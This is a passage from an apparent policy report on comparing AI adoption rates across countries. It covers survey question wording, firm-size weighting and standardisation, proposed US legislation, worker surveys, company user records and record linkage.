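| Error | Margins of error and response rates | Small gaps between countries may be due to chance |

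A legal definition of AI would not resolve the issue in the first row. The Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) warns that ordinary respondents may not understand a highly technical definition, and that a vague one can lead a survey to count too many or too few users.

American law may also end up with two definitions. The *AI Workforce Assessment and Research Enhancement Act* (2026), or AWARE Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would use a definition from 2020 that covers machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions but does not mention generating text or images. The September order that renamed AI gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

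Respondents need a list of familiar examples, and the list has to change as the technology does. If firms tick each item separately, statisticians can add a new one, such as agents, and still calculate the rate on the old list by counting the firms that ticked at least one of the original items.

Margins of error are easy to publish but cover only part of the uncertainty. Suppose two countries each survey 1,000 randomly chosen firms and find adoption rates of 20% and 22%. The 90% margin of error for the difference is about three points, so the whole gap could be due to chance.

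Nonresponse can also bias the estimates. The BTOS is voluntary, and roughly nine in ten firms do not answer. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the bureau adjusts for this by state, industry and firm size, but the largest of its three size classes covers all firms with 20 or more employees. If firms with 1,000 employees answer less often than firms with 25, the adjustment cannot correct for it. This matters little when every firm counts equally, because so few firms are large, but it could distort an employment-weighted rate.

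### Why each country needs two rates

An invented example shows how much weighting can matter. Two countries differ only in how many firms they have of each size. In both, 20% of firms with 5 workers and 60% of firms with 200 workers use AI.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with 5 workers | 90 | 98 |
| Firms with 200 workers | 10 | 2 |
| Firms using AI, on average | 18 + 6 = 24 | 19.6 + 1.2 = 20.8 |
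| All workers | 2,450 | 890 |
| Workers at firms using AI | 90 + 1,200 = 1,290 | 98 + 240 = 338 |
| **Firm-weighted rate** | **24%** | **20.8%** |
| **Employment-weighted rate** | **52.7%** | **38%** |

Country A leads by about 3 percentage points on one measure and 15 on the other, although firms of the same size are equally likely to use AI in both countries. A survey with Eurostat's cut-off of 10 employees would show no gap, because it would cover only the large firms, 60% of which use AI in each country.

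### When to adjust for firm size

Statisticians can remove the effect of firm size by applying one common mix of firms to both countries, a method called standardisation:

standardised rate = sum over size classes of (share of the class in the common mix × country's adoption rate in the class)

If both countries have the same mix of 94 small firms and 6 large ones, each has a firm-weighted rate of 22.4% and an employment-weighted rate of 48.7%.

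This adjustment is right for testing whether similar firms adopt AI equally quickly. If Country B's government wanted to know whether its small businesses were unusually hesitant, the standardised rates would correctly show that they were not.

Adjusting for firm size is wrong for measuring how far AI has reached into each economy, because it hides that a smaller share of Country B's workers are employed at firms that use AI. If strict rules for larger employers keep Country B's firms small, those rules may also be holding back AI use, and the adjustment would remove an effect that the government should know about.

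The same choice affects the American lead over Europe. In Bick and colleagues' figures, the lead is 10.9 percentage points between the workforces as they are, but only 4.8 between similar workers.

Standardisation does not always give a clear winner either. Suppose Country B's rates were instead 25% for small firms and 50% for large ones. On the common mix, Country B's overall rate would be higher than Country A's if every firm counted equally (26.5% against 22.4%), but lower if firms were weighted by employment (43% against 48.7%). Statistical offices should therefore publish the rate for each size class, so that readers can see where each country is ahead.

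### Asking firms the same questions

The St. Louis Fed wants the BTOS and the Eurostat survey to converge, though it admits this is "easier said than done". The OECD could help because it already publishes model questionnaires on technology use. National statistical offices can change or ignore these questionnaires, so a model question improves comparisons only if countries use its exact wording.

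Researchers have already managed such coordination. According to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the teams that ran the four-country survey of executives asked firms in each country identical questions. But each team surveyed its own sample, and asking identical questions did not make the samples equally representative.

Once a year, the Census Bureau could add Eurostat's list of eight technologies to the BTOS, and Eurostat could add the bureau's single question to its survey. Both offices would keep their own questions, so each could continue its existing series while also producing a figure comparable to the other's.

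The usual objection is that surveys burden firms. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement A* (2025) allows a rough estimate of that burden. Firms spend up to 132,500 hours a year answering the survey, which the bureau values at $5.5 million. A ten-minute supplement accounts for a fifth of those hours, or about $1.1 million. The bureau puts the survey's cost to the government at about $2.2 million a year.

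If Eurostat's list took one minute to answer, the 159,000 responses that the bureau expects in one 12-week cycle would take 2,650 hours of firms' time, worth about $110,000. Translation, testing and analysis would cost extra. The change would be cheap but slow, because the bureau must get approval from the White House budget office and allow 30 days for public comment.

The Census Bureau plans to repeat the survey's AI supplement and move three AI questions into the regular questionnaire, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). The three questions cover generative AI, its effect on the number of employees, and its effect on new employees. Only firms that report using AI would see them, which limits the burden of responding.

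*The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) summarises a bill in Congress that would require the BTOS to ask about AI adoption and its effects on the workforce every quarter for ten years. Each firm already gets the survey every 12 weeks, so the schedule would hardly change.

The AWARE Act would require the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) to start collecting figures on AI use within 18 months of becoming law. A House committee has advanced it, according to Traders Union's *House committee advances bill to expand AI workforce data collection*. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

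Neither the text of the AWARE Act nor the summary of the AI DATA Act mentions surveys in other countries. The two bills could therefore produce much better American data without making it easier to compare with Europe's. It would help to add a sentence telling the agencies to include internationally agreed questions where they exist.

### Changing a question without losing the series

Improving the wording of a survey question makes new answers hard to compare with old ones, as happened when the BTOS changed its AI question in November 2025. A government shutdown made the comparison harder, because the Census Bureau collected no data for the six weeks before the new question began. The last answers to the old question and the first answers to the new one therefore come from different months, and no one can tell exactly how much of the increase in reported AI use was real growth.

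An overlap period avoids this. The survey office randomly assigns each firm the old or the new wording, then compares the two groups. With about 20,000 responses per release, the margin of error for the difference would be around one percentage point after two weeks and 0.4 points after 12. (The survey's weights would make both somewhat wider.) Statisticians could then convert older figures:

converted figure = old figure × (rate with new wording ÷ rate with old wording)

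Each industry would need its own conversion, because the new wording raised the rate proportionally much more in manufacturing than in professional services. Twelve weeks should be enough to estimate the conversion in large industries. A small industry with low adoption might need longer, because the margin of error would be about two percentage points in an industry that makes up 3% of respondents.

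The conversion also becomes less reliable the further back it is applied from the overlap between the two series. In 2023 firms may have used AI for a different mix of production, marketing and administration than in 2025, in which case the ratio between the results from the two wordings would also have differed.

### Asking workers as well

Surveys of firms can miss AI that employees use on their own, so a fair comparison also requires surveying workers. In a letter to the statistical agencies published by the Office of Senator Young, senators asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) to consider adding AI questions to the Current Population Survey, the main household survey of the American labour market. According to FedScoop, this year's federal spending law encouraged the BLS to study AI's effects on jobs but did not require it.

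The CPS set a good precedent by asking about computer use every few years from 1984 to 2003, and Bick and colleagues modelled their AI question on that one. If the CPS asked about AI using their wording, its results would be directly comparable with the matched worker survey from the start. Also adding the question from Eurostat's household survey, which asks about the previous three months, to the CPS would allow comparisons with the whole EU.

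The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* favours an annual CPS supplement that also asks non-users why they do not use AI. It acknowledges that the CPS cannot provide data on firms and has too few respondents to analyse some occupations in detail. Also, one person often answers for the whole household and may not know whether a spouse uses a chatbot at work.

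A cheaper option is to extend the matched survey to more countries. Bick and colleagues paid a survey company between $1.74 and $3.89 per completed response. At those prices, 3,000 responses in each of 30 countries would cost $157,000 to $350,000, not counting the researchers' time. This approach works only where online panels represent the workforce reasonably well. In countries where many workers are offline, interviewers would have to visit or telephone a random sample, which costs far more.

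### Counting users from company records

AI companies could tell statistical offices how many users they have in each country. In their letter, the senators suggest that the agencies work with private organisations to produce more public statistics. The Office of Senator Warner's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would set up a federal framework for combining data on AI deployment.

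A fair comparison between countries would require each AI company to report the same figures by user location: active accounts, amount of use, and the shares of use from individuals and businesses. Adding these up across companies would remove most of the single-company bias in the Claude and ChatGPT data. The companies already keep such records, so much of the work would be agreeing on definitions and checking the results.

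People with several accounts would still appear more than once. A small survey could correct for this without matching anyone's accounts:

number of users = total active accounts ÷ average number of accounts per user

If companies reported 60 million accounts in a country and a survey found that users had an average of 1.5 each, there would be 40 million users. If the true average were 1.7, there would be about 35 million, so a fair comparison would require an accurate survey.

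The companies will object that their user numbers are confidential. Statistical offices routinely handle confidential business data, usually by publishing only totals, but that works badly in an industry with so few companies. Suppose three companies have 80 million, 15 million and 5 million users in a country. If the office publishes the total of 100 million, the second company can subtract its own users and learn that the largest has at most 85 million, close to the actual 80 million. Offices normally withhold a total that would let one company estimate another's figure this closely.

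The office could instead publish a range, such as 40–45% of adults, or wait a year before releasing exact figures. The companies could also agree to publication, since some already publish part of this information. A harder problem is that a national office may have no power over a foreign company that has no local branch, so smaller countries would probably have to negotiate as a group.

### Linking answers to payroll and tax records

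Record linkage joins a firm's survey answers to information governments already hold. The AI DATA Act would require an annual report on AI and the workforce based on combined federal data, and the senators also ask agencies in their letter to link their records.

The United States has much of what it needs. The Census Bureau has two mature databases, one that follows businesses over time and one that connects employers with their workers (Jarmin, *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*). It also planned to start sharing some business survey data with the Bureau of Economic Analysis on 2 October 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Census Bureau Refreshes Business Money Quiz for 2026 Efficiency*. At a hearing in July, a witness asked lawmakers to add occupations to the wage records that employers already file (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). With that addition, researchers could see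 which jobs grow or shrink at firms that adopt AI.

Linkage would be less useful for comparing adoption than for studying AI's effects. In comparisons, it would mainly help statisticians check which firms answer the surveys. If tax records showed that firms with fast-growing sales were twice as likely to respond as other firms, statisticians could correct for the difference. Linkage places almost no burden on firms, though it requires legal agreements and secure facilities. Each country's statistical office could run the same analysis on its own data and share only the results, so countries would not have to exchange confidential records.

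It is better to ask firms what AI they use, and then estimate its effects on jobs from linked records, than to ask them to report those effects themselves. An employer may not know whether it would have cut the same jobs without AI. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* raises this doubt about several federal bills, questioning whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. New York's legislature has passed a bill that would require private employers to report AI's effects on their workforce, and its supporters were still urging the governor to sign it in August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

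### When almost everyone uses AI

Even a question about AI use that is perfectly matched across countries will eventually stop distinguishing between them. Nearly all Finnish firms in publishing and IT services already use AI, and if every country reached that level, their adoption rates would be almost the same. Most firms in Finnish construction and in Latvia do not use AI, so the question is still useful there, and statisticians should keep it and add others.

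A fair comparison would also measure how often people use AI and for how long. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) cites data from the workplace-monitoring company ActivTrak, in which 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools, or under 24 minutes of a 40-hour week. ActivTrak's customers do not represent any country's workforce, but the figure shows that a high adoption rate can include many light users.

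Stricter definitions of a user already exist. Microsoft counts someone as an active Copilot user after a single intentional action in 28 days, but it also tracks habitual users, who used it in at least nine of the past 12 weeks. A survey could ask about habitual use in similar terms.

Measuring the work of agents that act without a prompt requires a different approach, because frequency of use and time spent with AI don't capture it. Surveys could ask firms what share of the work AI does in a fixed list of common processes, such as handling invoices or answering customers. A firm that received 1,000 invoices in a month and had AI process 700 of them from start to finish would report 70%. Large firms probably have the records to answer, but many small ones would have to guess.

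### Which steps to take first

Asking firms the same questions would improve transatlantic comparisons the most. The first BTOS rate under the new question was 17%, half of the 34% that the St. Louis Fed projected from European data, and question wording is the best-supported explanation for most of the difference. The table ranks the steps by how much each would improve comparisons between countries that already have official surveys.

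| Rank | Step | What it would make comparable | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put the same questions to firms, with an overlap period | Adoption rates of American and European firms | About $110,000 of American firms' time a year |
| 2 | Publish rates by firm size, with both weightings and margins of error | Countries with different mixes of firms | Staff time, since offices already have the data |
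| 3 | Ask workers the same questions in more countries | Use and intensity, including use that managers miss | $157,000 to $350,000 for 30 countries with good online panels |
| 4 | Collect company records by country | Total use, including in countries without surveys | Common definitions and legal agreements |
| 5 | Link surveys to payroll and tax records | Mainly AI's effects, not adoption | Legal agreements and secure facilities |

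Most of the world should start with company records, because many countries have no regular survey of AI use to align. The second step should start immediately everywhere else, since it requires no new questions or permission to ask them.

### What can be compared now

Some comparisons are already reasonable. The matched worker survey supports the conclusion that American workers use AI more than workers in the six European countries, and for more of their working time. The executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues can help compare the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, if readers treat its rates as a guide to differences between countries and not as the true share of firms that use AI.

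Within Europe, the 2026 figures for Finland, Germany, Spain and Latvia cover firms of the same minimum size and are comparable enough to rank. The BTOS gives a usable trend from November 2025 to early October 2026, before the wording changed again. Microsoft's estimates can show a large rise within one country, such as the one in South Korea.

It would be unfair to rank American firms against European ones using the BTOS and Eurostat rates as published, or to rank countries on AI use in general using data on one company's customers. Comparing China's user count with figures for American or European adults requires adjusting it for age first, and even then the result is only a wide range. Anyone who claims that a gap is widening should report both the difference and the ratio, because one can grow while the other stays the same.
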